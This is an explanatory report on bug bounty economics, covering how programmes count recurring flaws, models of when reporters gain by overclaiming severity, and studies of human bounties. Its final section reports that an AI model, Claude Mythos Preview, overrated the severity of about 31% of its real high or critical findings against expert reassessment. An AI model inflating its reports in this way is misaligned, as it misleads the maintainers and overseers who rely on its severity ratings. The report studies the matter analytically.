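The root-cause test is easy to apply when fifty endpoints call one bad function. It is harder when a programmer has made the same mistake separately in ten places, because the root cause may be the programmer's habit, a missing safeguard or each of the ten lines of code. Organisations disagree about how many flaws to pay for in that case.

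| Organisation | Example of a recurring flaw | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | Ten database injections in different queries | Usually one bounty per separate repair |
| HackerOne | Seven access flaws across a small application | Three bounties and a discretionary bonus |
| Sherlock | The same unsafe number conversion in several contracts | Possibly one award |
| Wordfence | The same vulnerable code in several plugins | One base payment with a multiplier |

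HackerOne contrasts its example of seven access flaws with one of four flaws on a single endpoint of a large application. HackerOne recommends four full bounties in the second case because each flaw needs a change to a different line and the reporter had to search for the few unprotected places. The number of repairs and how easily someone could find the remaining flaws after seeing the first both matter here.

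Bugcrowd recommends one bounty if all 50 pages of an application lack protection against request forgery, because the programme can often turn it on everywhere with one change. If 45 pages have protection and five don't, it recommends five. The worse application therefore costs the programme less, which makes sense if bounties pay for separate repairs but not if they pay for the amount of danger uncovered. The same question would arise if an AI system were paid to report reward hacks and one faulty scoring script affected fifty tests.

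The organisation that pays also chooses the repair, so it has an incentive to describe many fixes as one. For example, it could block ten database injections with a single firewall rule and count that as one fix. Bugcrowd rejects this and counts repairs to the underlying code, because attackers often find ways around firewall rules. HackerOne says a programme should pay a new bounty if someone bypasses a fix after the report has closed as resolved. A reporter who knew several bypasses could exploit this by revealing them one at a time, so HackerOne forbids holding them back.

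Reporters and companies can disagree widely over whether reports describe separate flaws. In *Feedback on Duplicate Report Merging and Fair Bounty Consideration for High-Effort Findings*, a post on the public forum of the search software company Elastic, a reporter complained that more than 55 of their reports had been merged into one. They said the reports covered different endpoints, features and attack paths, many of which could make the service unavailable to all users. After more than five months without a bounty, they asked Elastic to reconsider both the severity and the payment, stressing the long nights they had spent on the work. Elastic replied that its staff would continue the discussion on the bounty platform.

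The post doesn't show how many repairs the flaws needed, so an outsider can't tell whether Elastic was right to merge the reports. Different endpoints and attack paths could still share a root cause, however long they took to find. HackerOne's standards do suggest a single discretionary bonus for an exceptionally thorough map of the places a flaw affects.

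## When does overclaiming pay, and which rules change that?

After deciding how many findings to file, a reporter must choose a severity tier for each, often without being sure which is right. Simple algebra shows when claiming the higher tier earns more on average, and how a payout rubric can lead a reporter to claim a tier they think is probably wrong, even if they describe the flaw accurately.

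### The choice between high and medium

Suppose a reporter in a Code4rena contest has found a real flaw that is either high, worth 10 shares of the prize pool, or medium, worth 3. Three numbers decide which claim is better:

- *p* is the reporter's belief, from 0 to 1, that the flaw is really high.
- *q* is the chance that the judge pays nothing for an overclaim. Code4rena allows a judge to mark a technically valid report as insufficient for "clearly overinflated severity", and an insufficient report earns no award.
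- *k* is the fraction of the high award that the reporter keeps after underclaiming. Judges at Code4rena may give 25%, 50% or 75% credit to a report that fails to identify or justify the highest severity.

Assume for now that the judge always recognises the true tier. A reporter who claims high gets 10 shares if they are right. If they are wrong, they get nothing with probability q and 3 shares otherwise. A reporter who claims medium gets 3 shares if they are right and 10k if the flaw is really high. The average earnings are:

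- Claim high: 10p + 3(1 − q)(1 − p)
- Claim medium: 10kp + 3(1 − p)

Subtracting the second from the first shows that claiming high pays when

10p(1 − k) > 3q(1 − p)

The left side is the expected loss from underclaiming, and the right side is the expected loss from overclaiming. The two are equal when p = 3q / [10(1 − k) + 3q]. With k = 0.5 and q = 0.2, that threshold is 0.6/5.6, or 0.107, so a reporter who thinks the flaw has an 11% chance of being high earns more on average by claiming high. At 20%, the high claim earns an average of 3.92 shares and the medium claim 3.40, so the reporter makes 15% more by claiming high, even though they expect that claim to be wrong four times out of five.

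The table gives the threshold for other values. The chances of forfeiture are illustrative.

| Chance that an overclaim earns nothing (q) | 25% credit for underclaiming | 50% credit | 75% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 23.1% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 37.5% | 54.5% |

Under a neutral rubric, the threshold would be 50%, and reporters would claim whichever tier they thought more likely. Only one cell in the table reaches 50%, the one where the judge refuses to pay for any overclaim.

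The model simplifies Code4rena's rules. "Underclaiming" here means leaving the high impact out of the report, since a report that demonstrates the full impact under a medium label might still get full credit. The partial-credit percentages are meant for groups of duplicates. If nobody else found the flaw, the judge may downgrade it to medium, which makes k equal to 0.3 and lowers the threshold to 7.9%. In a group, Code4rena divides the shares in proportion to credit, so half credit can reduce the award by less than half. If the only other report gets full credit and the judge selects it for publication, a half-credit report keeps about 64% of its full-credit award, and the threshold rises to about 14%.

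### Free corrections, partial credit and wide gaps

If a judge only corrects the tier, q is zero and a reporter loses nothing by overclaiming. As long as underclaiming carries some penalty, a reporter who sees even a slight chance that the flaw is high-severity then does better by claiming that it is.

Partial credit also pushes claims upward, but it gives reporters a reason to demonstrate the full impact. If k were 1, a reporter facing any risk of forfeiture would do best to claim medium, however sure they were that the flaw was high, and the judge would have to work out the real impact. For a threshold of 50%, k must equal 1 − 0.3q. If q is 0.2, k is 94%, so a reporter who underclaims should lose only 6% of the award, far less than the smallest reduction Code4rena gives as an example.

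The gap between tiers also affects the threshold. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* describes a scheme that gave nothing for low findings and weighted a high finding at five times a medium one. With the same q of 0.2 and k of 0.5, that ratio lowers the threshold from 10.7% to 7.4%. Sherlock now lists these contest rules as deprecated and replaced by a service called Audit Engine.

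Gaps can be wider in ordinary bounties. In July 2024 Sherlock's own bounty on Immunefi, a platform for blockchain projects, offered $25,000 for one tier and between $50,000 and $500,000 for critical flaws. The same formula gives a threshold of 17% at the minimum critical award and 2% at the maximum.

A finding's severity tier can also determine the size of the prize pool. In the *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition*, the pool was $50,000 if the most severe valid finding was low and $200,000 if it was medium. Zellic, the security company behind Code4rena, describes a standard contest in which the customer gets 96% of the pool back if there are no high or medium findings. If only one reporter has a finding that might rate medium, the judge's rating determines whether that reporter collects most of the pool or the customer gets it back.

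Forfeiture deters overclaiming least at this lower boundary. A reporter who files a low finding on its own as medium risks little, because it would have earned little or nothing as a low. The right side of the inequality is therefore close to zero whatever q is, and a reporter with a doubtful medium nearly always does better to file it as medium unless some other penalty applies.

### When judges make mistakes

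The model has so far assumed a perfect judge. Now let *a* be the chance that the judge wrongly accepts a medium flaw as high. An overclaim on a medium flaw then gains 7 shares with probability a and loses 3 with probability q, so the high claim pays when

10p(1 − k) + (1 − p)(7a − 3q) > 0

If 7a is greater than 3q, this holds even when p is zero. With q at 0.2, exaggeration is profitable for a reporter who is certain the flaw is medium if the judge wrongly accepts more than about 8.6% of overclaims. Experienced raters in the survey by Wunder and colleagues often disagreed about CVSS answers, so an error rate that high is plausible when a tier depends on a contested answer. The survey didn't measure how often contest judges make such mistakes, though.

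Let p be the chance, in the reporter's own estimate, that a flaw is high severity. A reporter who claims high severity when p is 0.2 is gambling on real uncertainty, while one who does so when p is zero is counting on the judge to make a mistake. Their reports may look the same, but better evidence about the flaw would change only the first reporter's claim.

### Refusing to pay for an inflated report

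Forfeiture raises q, but the word "clearly" in Code4rena's rule limits the increase. A judge can easily call a severity claim clearly overinflated if no competent reporter could have believed it, but can hardly do so if the flaw had a 40% chance of being high severity. q therefore probably falls as p rises, so forfeiture deters gross exaggeration but does little about doubtful cases near the boundary.

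Forfeiture can also punish honest misjudgement as harshly as deliberate exaggeration. A reporter who found a real medium-severity flaw and sincerely overrated it can lose all 3 shares. Code4rena's rule on good citizenship doesn't protect them, because the *Submission guidelines* measure a participant's contribution "by impact rather than intent".

Who gains when a reporter is refused payment depends on how the programme is funded. An ordinary bounty programme keeps the money it doesn't pay, which gives it a reason to judge accurate reports exaggerated. In a Code4rena contest, the forfeited shares usually benefit the other reporters, though the customer may gain if the forfeited report was the only high or medium finding.

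Judges can go further than refusing one report. After repeated low-quality submissions, Code4rena lets a judge invalidate everything a reporter filed in that contest, and serious or repeated abuse can lead to a suspension or ban. Let *F* be the value, in shares, of whatever an overclaimer loses beyond the report itself. With a perfect judge again, claiming high pays when

10p(1 − k) > q(3 + F)(1 − p)

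If k is 0.5 and q is 0.2, F has to be 22 shares to bring the threshold to 50%, which is more than two high findings are worth. A productive reporter may have that much at stake in one contest, but someone with a new account and a single report has almost nothing to lose.

### Reputation scores

With a reputation score, an overclaim today reduces future earnings, which adds to F. Code4rena's *Signal metrics* defines its score, "signal", as the number of valid high and medium findings divided by the number of high and medium findings a reporter has submitted. Code4rena calculates signal after three such submissions and uses it to ration several privileges.

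| Signal | Reports per contest | Reports per contest if verified | Appeal comments if verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet, or below 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.4 or more | 10 | No limit | No limit |

"Verified" reporters have proved their identity and supplied tax information. Unverified reporters can't comment on judging decisions.

The Signal score does little to deter someone from reporting a medium flaw as high. If the judge corrects the tier, the report still counts as a success because the finding is a valid medium. The score falls only if the judge rejects the report, for example as clearly overinflated.

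Code4rena leaves downgrades to low out of the signal calculation. It says this is meant to discourage severity inflation, but the rule seems to work against that purpose at the boundary between medium and low. Suppose a reporter has 8 valid findings out of 10, then files two low findings as medium. If Code4rena counted those as failures, the reporter's signal would drop from 0.80 to 0.67. Leaving them out keeps it at 0.80, so the attempt doesn't hurt the reporter's reputation. Code4rena says it expects to change how it treats these downgrades.

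The steps in the table also let successful reporters file many invalid findings without losing privileges. Someone with 18 valid findings out of 20 could file 25 more that are invalid and keep every privilege, because their signal would still be 0.4, whereas one invalid finding could cut off access for a reporter just above that level.

Code4rena's submission limits burden newcomers most. An unverified newcomer can file one report per contest, and a collection of low findings counts as one report, just as a high finding does. According to Code4rena's *Submission limits*, the cap encourages newer participants to concentrate on their riskiest and best findings. It should reduce mass filing, but it also gives a newcomer with one doubtful medium finding and several solid low ones a reason to submit the doubtful one. Researchers ranked in the top 50 at Sherlock, Cantina or Immunefi can ask Code4rena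 to waive the newcomer limits for their first three contests.

Sherlock used a simpler test in its contests, withholding payouts until an account had at least two valid findings and at least 20% of its submissions since July 2023 were valid. Once the account met both conditions, Sherlock paid the withheld money in full. A reporter could therefore keep filing four invalid findings for each valid one and still be paid. Because low findings counted as invalid, the test put some limit on inflating them to medium, but a medium finding overclaimed as high still counted as valid.

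HackerOne's reputation points have much the same gap, since HackerOne lists no deduction for a severity downgrade. All three systems mainly measure whether a reporter finds real problems, which a reporter can do very well while exaggerating the severity of each one.

### Entry deposits

A deposit gives even a reporter with no reputation something to lose. *Potential judging setup*, a draft plan for Sherlock's contests, suggested that each competitor might eventually put down 20 USDC (a digital currency that tracks the US dollar) "so people have something to lose".

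A $20 deposit would hardly affect the choice of tier. If a share is worth $1,000, losing the deposit along with the report adds 0.02 to F and raises the threshold from 10.7% to 10.8%. Raising it to 50% would take a $22,000 deposit. Under the draft, each competitor would also have made only one deposit per contest, so filing a hundred reports would have required no more money than filing one.

Deposits are better suited to discouraging worthless reports, which have only a slim chance of earning anything. Sherlock once charged a penalty for invalid contest findings, then replaced it with the two payout tests. In its bounties, it doesn't return the deposit for bugs that are publicly known or come from a previous audit, but this doesn't affect someone who exaggerates a new flaw. Cantina's *Spearbit Bounty* (2024) stated that it required no deposit.

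Deposits are hardest on people with little spare money, including those who are confident in their findings but can't afford to have cash tied up during a dispute. If a programme could keep the deposit whenever it disagreed about severity, it would also have one more reason to disagree.

### Proof that rises with the claim

A programme can instead make the higher tier harder to claim, as Code4rena does by requiring stronger proof for more valuable claims. Code4rena considers proof insufficient if the judge would have to do further research or write code to validate the claim. It also sets a higher burden of proof for findings based on automated tools.

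Suppose proving the high impact takes the reporter extra time worth *c* shares. Claiming high then pays when 10p(1 − k) > 3q(1 − p) + c. If c is 1, the threshold in the main example rises from 10.7% to 28.6%. A reporter who tries to build the high-impact attack and fails also learns that p is lower than they thought, which they wouldn't learn from paying a fee. If the judge accepts only a working demonstration of high impact, an overclaim can't succeed, and q and the reporter's optimism matter less.

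A proof requirement has this effect only if it differs between tiers. In contests on code written for Ethereum and similar blockchains, Code4rena normally requires a runnable proof of concept for both high and medium findings. This makes it harder to pass off a low finding as medium, but no harder to claim high instead of medium. Reporters with a signal of 0.4 or more don't have to include a proof, although Code4rena recommends it. The exemption saves skilled people time, but it removes a check on the reporters with the most reputation to spare.

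A reporter who lacks proof can have the severity corrected instead of forfeiting the reward. Code4rena's *Severity categorization* caps certain findings about faulty event records (logs that other software may rely on) at low if the reporter doesn't demonstrate a wider impact. This is gentler on an honest reporter, but it also means that a reporter risks little by making an unsupported claim.

Immunefi's feasibility standards instead restrict which practical obstacles researchers and projects may cite when they discuss severity. A project can't lower a bug's severity tier by pointing to a countermeasure that would be infeasible or would require unconventional action. Rules like these settle some doubtful questions in advance, which leaves less room for exaggeration and protects reporters from a programme that wants to pay less.

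Strict proof requirements are hardest on reporters who can spot a serious flaw but lack the time or skill to build the full attack. If c is high enough, they will claim medium severity or report nothing, even when p is well above 50%. Some attacks are also hard to demonstrate without risking harm to real systems.

### Appeals

An appeal can correct a wrongful forfeiture, but it also gives an exaggerated claim another chance. Suppose each review has an independent 5% chance of accepting a medium flaw as high. One appeal raises that chance to 9.75%, which is above the 8.6% break-even point for the overclaimer in the example above. Platforms therefore limit appeals or charge for them.

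Code4rena rations appeal comments by signal, as the table shows, and its decisions are final when the comment period closes. According to Sherlock's *Community judging*, reporters in its contests had 24 hours to escalate a decision and gave up two points of judging signal to do so. Judging signal was a separate score that determined the weight of a person's vote. Escalating took no money, but Sherlock didn't refund the points, so a reporter who escalated a hopeless case lost voting weight.

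Sherlock has three levels of decision for its bounties. A Sherlock employee rules first. Sherlock acknowledges that this employee may be biased because the platform earns money only when a bug is paid for. Either side can then pay $1,000 to take the case to a seven-member committee, which has a week to decide. After that, either side can pay about $15,000 more to take it to UMA's Optimistic Oracle, an outside dispute-resolution service. The two sides can also negotiate under supervision for up to 14 days.

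If the winner doesn't get the fee back, an appeal pays when the chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the two payouts exceeds the fee. If the dispute is over whether a report earns $25,000 or $50,000, the reporter needs more than a 4% chance of winning to justify a $1,000 fee, and more than 60% to justify a $15,000 one. If the higher payout is $500,000, a chance of just over 3% justifies even the $15,000 fee.

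A flat fee therefore blocks small disputes, including justified ones, and leaves the largest exaggerations worth pursuing. A reporter underpaid by $900 can't profitably appeal. The fee does apply to both sides, so a programme that thinks Sherlock's judge set the bounty too high has to pay it too.

### Reporters who don't check their own work

Some wrong claims come from people who never checked them. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) presents an economic model of this problem. Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. HackerOne's figure was 54% before it introduced quality measures in 2015 and, by its own account, about 25% afterwards. Those measures let programmes require a minimum record of accuracy and limit how often each person could report.

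In the model, a reporter spends time *t* looking for flaws and time *v* checking them. The search turns up D(t) possible flaws, of which a fraction Φ are real. The reporter submits everything except the ones their own checks have ruled out. If the bounty is *b* and an hour of their time is worth *W*, they earn

b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

Time spent checking only lowers the reporter's net payoff, because it removes invalid reports, which earn nothing anyway, and leaves the number of valid ones unchanged. The reporter's best choice is therefore v = 0, and the programme has to sort real flaws from false ones at its own expense.

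Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only reporters whose share of valid reports is high enough. A rate limit caps the number of reports each person can file. They modelled their own proposal, a "validation reward", as a deduction from the reporter's pay for every invalid report, possibly alongside higher bounties.

In their numerical example, one possible flaw in five is real, a valid report is worth 10 to the programme, and processing any report costs 1. The table shows the largest improvement in the programme's net benefit compared with having no policy.

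| Policy | All reporters equally good at checking | Some reporters worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The rate limit was also the easiest to get wrong. A limit that was slightly too tight or too loose lost much of its benefit and could leave the programme worse off than no policy. The deduction worked best when reporters varied, because each could decide how much checking was worth doing, whereas the accuracy threshold applied the same standard to everyone. All three policies could discourage people from taking part if the bounty was too low. The researchers chose the formulas and numbers behind these results, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. They reported similar patterns with other reasonable values.

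Laszka and colleagues modelled validity but not severity, though their reasoning also applies to the choice of tier. Suppose a reporter with p = 0.3 would otherwise claim high. Checking the true tier before filing is worth 3q(1 − p) to them, or 0.42 shares when q is 0.2, because it avoids a possible forfeiture. If checking costs more than that, they will file the high claim unchecked. If the judge only ever corrects the tier, checking is worth nothing to them, as in the original model.

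A severity version of the deduction would take a fixed amount from every report whose tier the judge lowers, instead of occasional forfeiture. With 75% credit for underclaiming, a deduction of 2.5 shares puts the threshold at 50%. A reporter who overclaims a medium flaw keeps half a share, and a reporter who thinks the two tiers equally likely would gain 1.25 shares by finding out which is right. With 50% credit, keeping the threshold at 50% would take a deduction of 5 shares. A medium finding earns less than that, so the programme would have to take the rest from a deposit or from the reporter's other winnings.

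## What do studies of human bounties show about pay and exaggeration?

Economic models of bounties assume that reporters respond to changes in pay. Awards in Google's main bounty programme stayed much the same from 2013 until July 2024, when the company raised them, giving researchers a chance to test this assumption. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), all affiliated with Google, used the company's internal records to study what happened after the increase.

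### Google triples its top award

Google's programme pays according to what a flaw lets an attacker do and which system it affects. Google sorts its systems into numbered tiers by importance, so "Tier 0" describes the affected system rather than the severity of the flaw. The top award for a flaw in a Tier 0 system rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while awards for the least important systems barely changed.

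Google also split some of its categories into narrower ones. The table shows the maximum award for a logic flaw that bypasses a major security control in one of the most important systems.

| What the flaw exposes | May 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive personal data | $13,337 | $50,000 |
| Other personal or confidential data | $13,337 | $31,337 |
| Other data or systems | $13,337 | $13,337 |

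Arguing that the exposed data was especially sensitive gained a reporter nothing under the old rubric but could be worth $36,663 under the new one. The change therefore gave people a reason to search harder and a new reason to exaggerate.

Wang and colleagues counted 957 vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024 and, for comparison, 367 in two other Google programmes that hadn't changed their posted awards. They left out duplicates and anything found through special grants or events. They stopped at the end of 2024 because AI bug-hunting tools spread in 2025 and other companies raised their awards.

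They first compared monthly averages before and after the change. This comparison can mislead if the numbers were already rising, so they also used a regression discontinuity design, which fits a trend to the data on each side of July 2024 and measures the jump between the two trends. The p-value is the chance of seeing a jump at least that large if the raise had made no difference.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Estimated jump | p-value of jump |
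|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.1 | 0.27 |
| Rated high or critical | 9.9 | 15.3 | 6.3 | 0.42 |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.067 |
| In a Tier 0 system | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.028 |

The averages rose in every row, but only the increase for Tier 0 systems is hard to attribute to chance. Even that row covers few bugs, roughly 6 in the 18 months before the raise and 20 in the 6 months after. Wang and colleagues call it their closest thing to causal evidence but warn that outside events could still have contributed. When they removed bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separate, newly publicised programme that October, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports remained.

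The researchers also calculated elasticities, which divide the percentage change in the number of bugs by the percentage change in the average award paid. The elasticity was 0.21 for all bugs and 0.24 for those rated high or critical, so doubling the average award went with about a quarter more bugs rated high or critical. For Tier 0 systems it was 7.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4. These figures are rough, partly because the average award paid can change for reasons other than a change in the posted awards. In the two comparison programmes, it rose by 76% with no comparable change in the posted awards.

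Most of the people who responded to the raise were already good at finding bugs. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them found unusually many bugs in their first six months. None of that group had moved over from another Google programme. Veterans, who had submitted at least one report before the raise, also found more Tier 0 bugs and wrote more exceptional reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that higher pay attracts professionals, while ordinary users who find a bug by chance need only enough to make reporting it worth the trouble.

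### Only the reviewers' ratings

The Google study uses the severity ratings that Google's reviewers assigned. Its data doesn't include the severity that reporters claimed, so the study can't show whether higher pay led to more severity inflation. If the raise had prompted hundreds of people to call medium flaws critical and the reviewers had corrected every claim, the results would look the same. The study also covers only accepted vulnerabilities, and most reports to Google never lead to one.

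Exaggeration would show up in this data only if it fooled reviewers into rating a larger share of bugs high or critical. The high share rose by 3.7 percentage points and the critical share by 0.2, but neither change was statistically significant. The medium share fell by 7.2 points and the low share rose by 3.2. Reporters clearly shifted towards more important systems, while the reviewers' severity ratings changed much less. This is mildly reassuring about Google's reviewers, but it is little evidence of how severe reporters claimed their bugs were.

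### Reporters who expected more

Bug hunters' complaints give some idea of how often they and the programmes disagree. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. The research began in 2019, well before AI-written reports became common.

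Twenty-six of the 56 hunters listed dissatisfaction with a programme's response. The researchers defined this as getting a lower reward than expected, for example because the programme had downgraded the severity. It ranked second among 16 challenges, just behind slow or missing replies. The researchers turned the ratings into scores that can be used to estimate how often a hunter would rate one challenge above another. Disappointing rewards scored 0.120 and duplicate reports 0.078, so a hunter would rate the disappointing reward as the bigger problem about 61% of the time (0.120 / (0.120 + 0.078)).

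In the interviews, 16 of the 24 hunters recalled disagreeing with a programme's evaluation of a bug. The disputes were usually about severity, whether the flaw counted at all, whether it was a duplicate, or whether the hunter could publish it. Eight thought programme staff had misunderstood reports. Five suspected companies deliberately tricked hunters to avoid paying. One of them described programmes that ask for more information, fix the bug, lower its severity and then stop replying.

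Akgul and colleagues caution against treating the interview counts as rates, since each person discussed only some of the factors. They also heard only from reporters, and a downgrade feels unfair to someone who sincerely overrated a flaw, even when the programme is right. None of the 54 factors was about reporters exaggerating their own findings, so the survey can't show how many of these disappointments began with an inflated claim.

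Platforms use reputation scores to discourage bad reports. In the survey, hunters ranked money first among ten benefits of bug bounties and reputation ninth, which suggests that losing points may deter them less than losing pay. Some still had reason to protect their scores, because a good reputation brought invitations to private programmes.

A programme that wrongly downgrades reports can also lose future ones. Two interviewees said they might keep a potential bug to themselves to avoid an argument over whether it was in scope. Another said that exploiting bugs becomes more attractive when programmes are frustrating to deal with. Eight interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five positively. Four thought the platforms favoured the companies that pay them.

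### What a programme gains from a lower tier

The suspicion has some basis. Once a programme has read a report, it can fix the flaw whatever it pays, so lowering the tier saves money with no immediate downside.

The cost comes later, if reporters learn to expect it. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a race between ethical hackers, who report severe flaws for a bounty, and malicious hackers, who exploit them. The software vendor announces its bounties, and then everyone decides how hard to search. The best effort for an expert ethical hacker is

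effort = K × (p + r) / [c × (n + m)]

Here K is the chance that the software still contains a severe flaw, p is the bounty, r is the value of the reputation gained, and c reflects the cost of searching. There are n ethical hackers and m malicious ones. Hackers put in less effort when they have more rivals, because each is less likely to find the flaw first.

In a note, Gal-Or and colleagues consider what happens if the vendor downgrades a truly severe flaw with probability φ. The expected reward falls to (1 − φ)(p + r), and effort falls in the same proportion. If the vendor wrongly downgrades 30% of severe flaws, hackers put in 30% less effort. Ignoring reputation, a vendor that offered $10,000 would have to offer about $14,300 to restore the original effort.

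Their main analysis sets φ to zero and so leaves out the effect on the vendor, but their equations can be used to calculate it. Suppose there are five hackers on each side, K is 0.5, and the reward divided by the search cost is 10 for both sides. Each side is then equally likely to find the flaw first. If the vendor wrongly downgrades 30% of severe flaws and pays nothing for them, its expected bounty bill falls by 36%, but malicious hackers now find the flaw first 54% of the time. The vendor loses overall if a breach costs more than about 4.3 times the bounty, which is a low threshold for a severe flaw.

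A vendor that thinks ahead therefore has good reason to rate reports fairly. But the employee judging one report may care more about this quarter's budget, and hackers can respond only to downgrading they know about. If hackers can't tell which programmes downgrade reports, they may trust all programmes a little less, including the fair ones.

Expecting a downgrade also gives reporters a reason to exaggerate. If a judge usually lowers claims by one tier, a reporter who claims the true tier is underpaid. As more reporters inflate their claims to compensate, the judge has more reason to downgrade. Neither the survey nor the model tests whether this happens. If it does, it would be hard to tell whether the inflation or the downgrading came first.

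### Maintainers who don't pay the bounty

For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2025), Ayala, Ngo and Garcia surveyed maintainers who had handled reports through huntr, a platform that pays the bounties itself. Most of these maintainers therefore had no money to save by complaining about inflated severity, which makes such complaints harder to dismiss. The researchers asked 51 maintainers to list the benefits and challenges of reviewing reports, had 90 rate those benefits and challenges, and interviewed 17. The 90 also included people from projects that used other bounty programmes, and some of those projects may have paid reporters themselves.

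The table gives the six highest-rated challenges out of 12. The scores work in the same way as those in the survey of hunters.

| Challenge | Listed by (of 51) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters focused on money or CVEs | 12 | 0.141 |
| Pressure to review quickly | 12 | 0.113 |
| Difficulty testing fixes | 5 | 0.112 |
| Overstated severity | 9 | 0.096 |
| Low-quality reports or spam | 22 | 0.094 |
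| Working out the practical impact | 11 | 0.085 |

More than twice as many maintainers listed spam as listed overstated severity, yet the two had almost the same score. This may be because a maintainer can simply close a worthless report, but an overstated report may describe a real flaw that they must fix while arguing about its severity.

These are the maintainers' opinions, and Ayala and colleagues didn't check them against the reports. Of the 90 who gave ratings, 62 had no security background, so some may have thought a claim was overstated because they didn't understand the attack. They seem to have known that judging severity was hard for them, since they rated help with calculating severity scores as the second most useful platform feature. Maintainers can also prefer a low rating for reasons other than money. Three interviewees felt that publishing a vulnerability made their project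 look bad.

The maintainers' top complaint was a focus on money or CVEs, but they didn't want to abolish bounties. Larger financial incentives tied for second among the features they wanted, and four interviewees said that outside bounties encouraged reporters to care about the problem. They most often listed a requirement for a working proof of concept, which would make reporters demonstrate more before being paid.

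A reporter can want a CVE even when no bounty is paid, because a published CVE with a high score looks good on a résumé. Ending a bounty therefore removes only part of the reward for exaggerating.

### When a low rating becomes a rejection

Figures for invalid reports include some severity inflation, along with fabrications, false alarms and reports about systems outside the programme's scope. Zheng and colleagues classified the reasons that programmes on HackerOne gave for rejecting reports of leaked information, the most common type of flaw in their data. One reason was that the finding was real but had too little impact to act on. A reporter who rated such a flaw medium may have inflated its severity, but the platform records a rejected report instead of a downgrade.

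Zheng and colleagues also compared pairs of very similar reports that had received different decisions, and found that reporters with better reputations tended to get the more favourable outcome. This may be unfair, or reviewers may be sensibly trusting people who have been right before when a report is ambiguous. Either way, if severity decisions work the same way, an exaggerated claim is most likely to succeed when the reporter has a good record. That would make reputation scores a weaker deterrent, because the reporters with the most to lose would be the least likely to get caught.

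The data can't show how common bad reports are, because it includes only reports that HackerOne had publicly disclosed. About 14% of these were invalid, a far smaller share than at curl. Programmes and reporters may be reluctant to publish their failures, so public reports probably make reporters look more accurate than they are.

### curl before and after the bounty

Google raised its awards, but curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. Over the following months, fabricated reports declined and the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15–16%.

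That is nearly the same as the 15.4% curl had recorded by October 2024, when it was still paying. curl offered bounties both while that share was normal and while it fell, so the bounty alone can't explain the fall. More likely, AI let people write a convincing report with almost no effort, while the bounty still gave them a reason to send one.

The recovery is just as hard to attribute to a single cause. AI tools improved over the same months, including at finding real flaws in curl's code. Someone who would have submitted a fabricated flaw in 2025 might have submitted a genuine one in 2026, regardless of what curl paid. Separating the two explanations would require comparing curl with a similar project that kept its bounty through the same period.

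The share of reports confirmed as valid doesn't show whether reporters exaggerated severity less. In October 2026, eight months after the payments ended, Stenberg said that reports which understate a flaw are "basically unheard of". If reporters made only random errors, like the raters who rescored flaws for Wunder and colleagues, some reports would understate severity.

Stenberg's remark suggests that submitted reports tend to overstate severity, but it doesn't show that money is the cause, since people may never submit the flaws they underrate. He gave no count and didn't compare paid reports with unpaid ones. If he is right about the months since February, though, reporters still overstate severity when no money is offered.

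### The missing downgrade rate

None of these studies measures the share of severity claims that judges lower across many programmes, which would be the most useful figure. The Google data includes the judge's rating but not the reporter's claim. The surveys of hunters and maintainers record how annoying respondents find disagreements, but not how many occur. Zheng and colleagues collected each report's severity and a timeline of its review, but used them to study validity.

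Even that figure would need careful interpretation, because it depends partly on how many flaws are really high-severity. Suppose honest reporters recognise 90% of high-severity flaws but mistake 20% of medium ones for high. If 10 of every 100 flaws in a programme are really high and the rest are medium, reporters will claim that 9 high flaws and 18 medium ones are high, so an accurate judge will lower 67% of their high claims. If 20 of every 100 are really high, the judge will lower only 47%.

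A programme with a high downgrade rate may have dishonest reporters, judges who rate flaws too low, or few serious flaws left to find. Google's raise could have lowered its downgrade rate by drawing people towards more valuable flaws, without making any reporter exaggerate less.

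## Do AI systems overrate severity when nobody pays them to?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a downgrade rate for an AI reporter, which the studies of human bounties lack. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. The model rates the severity of each flaw it finds, and outside experts rate some of them again. Nobody pays the model more for choosing a higher tier.

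### Why 89% agreement became 69%

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects by 22 May and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reassessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and 1,094 of those to be high or critical. By their ratings, the model had overrated the other 493, or 31% of the real flaws.

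Anthropic had reported much closer agreement six weeks earlier, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and chose the same severity tier as the model in 89% of cases. They came within one tier in 98%.

The difference in what the April and May figures measure doesn't explain the gap between them. A finding downgraded from high to medium can't count as exact agreement, so exact agreement among May's real findings was at most 69%. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap either, because a random sample of 198 would normally fall within 4 or 5 percentage points of the true rate.

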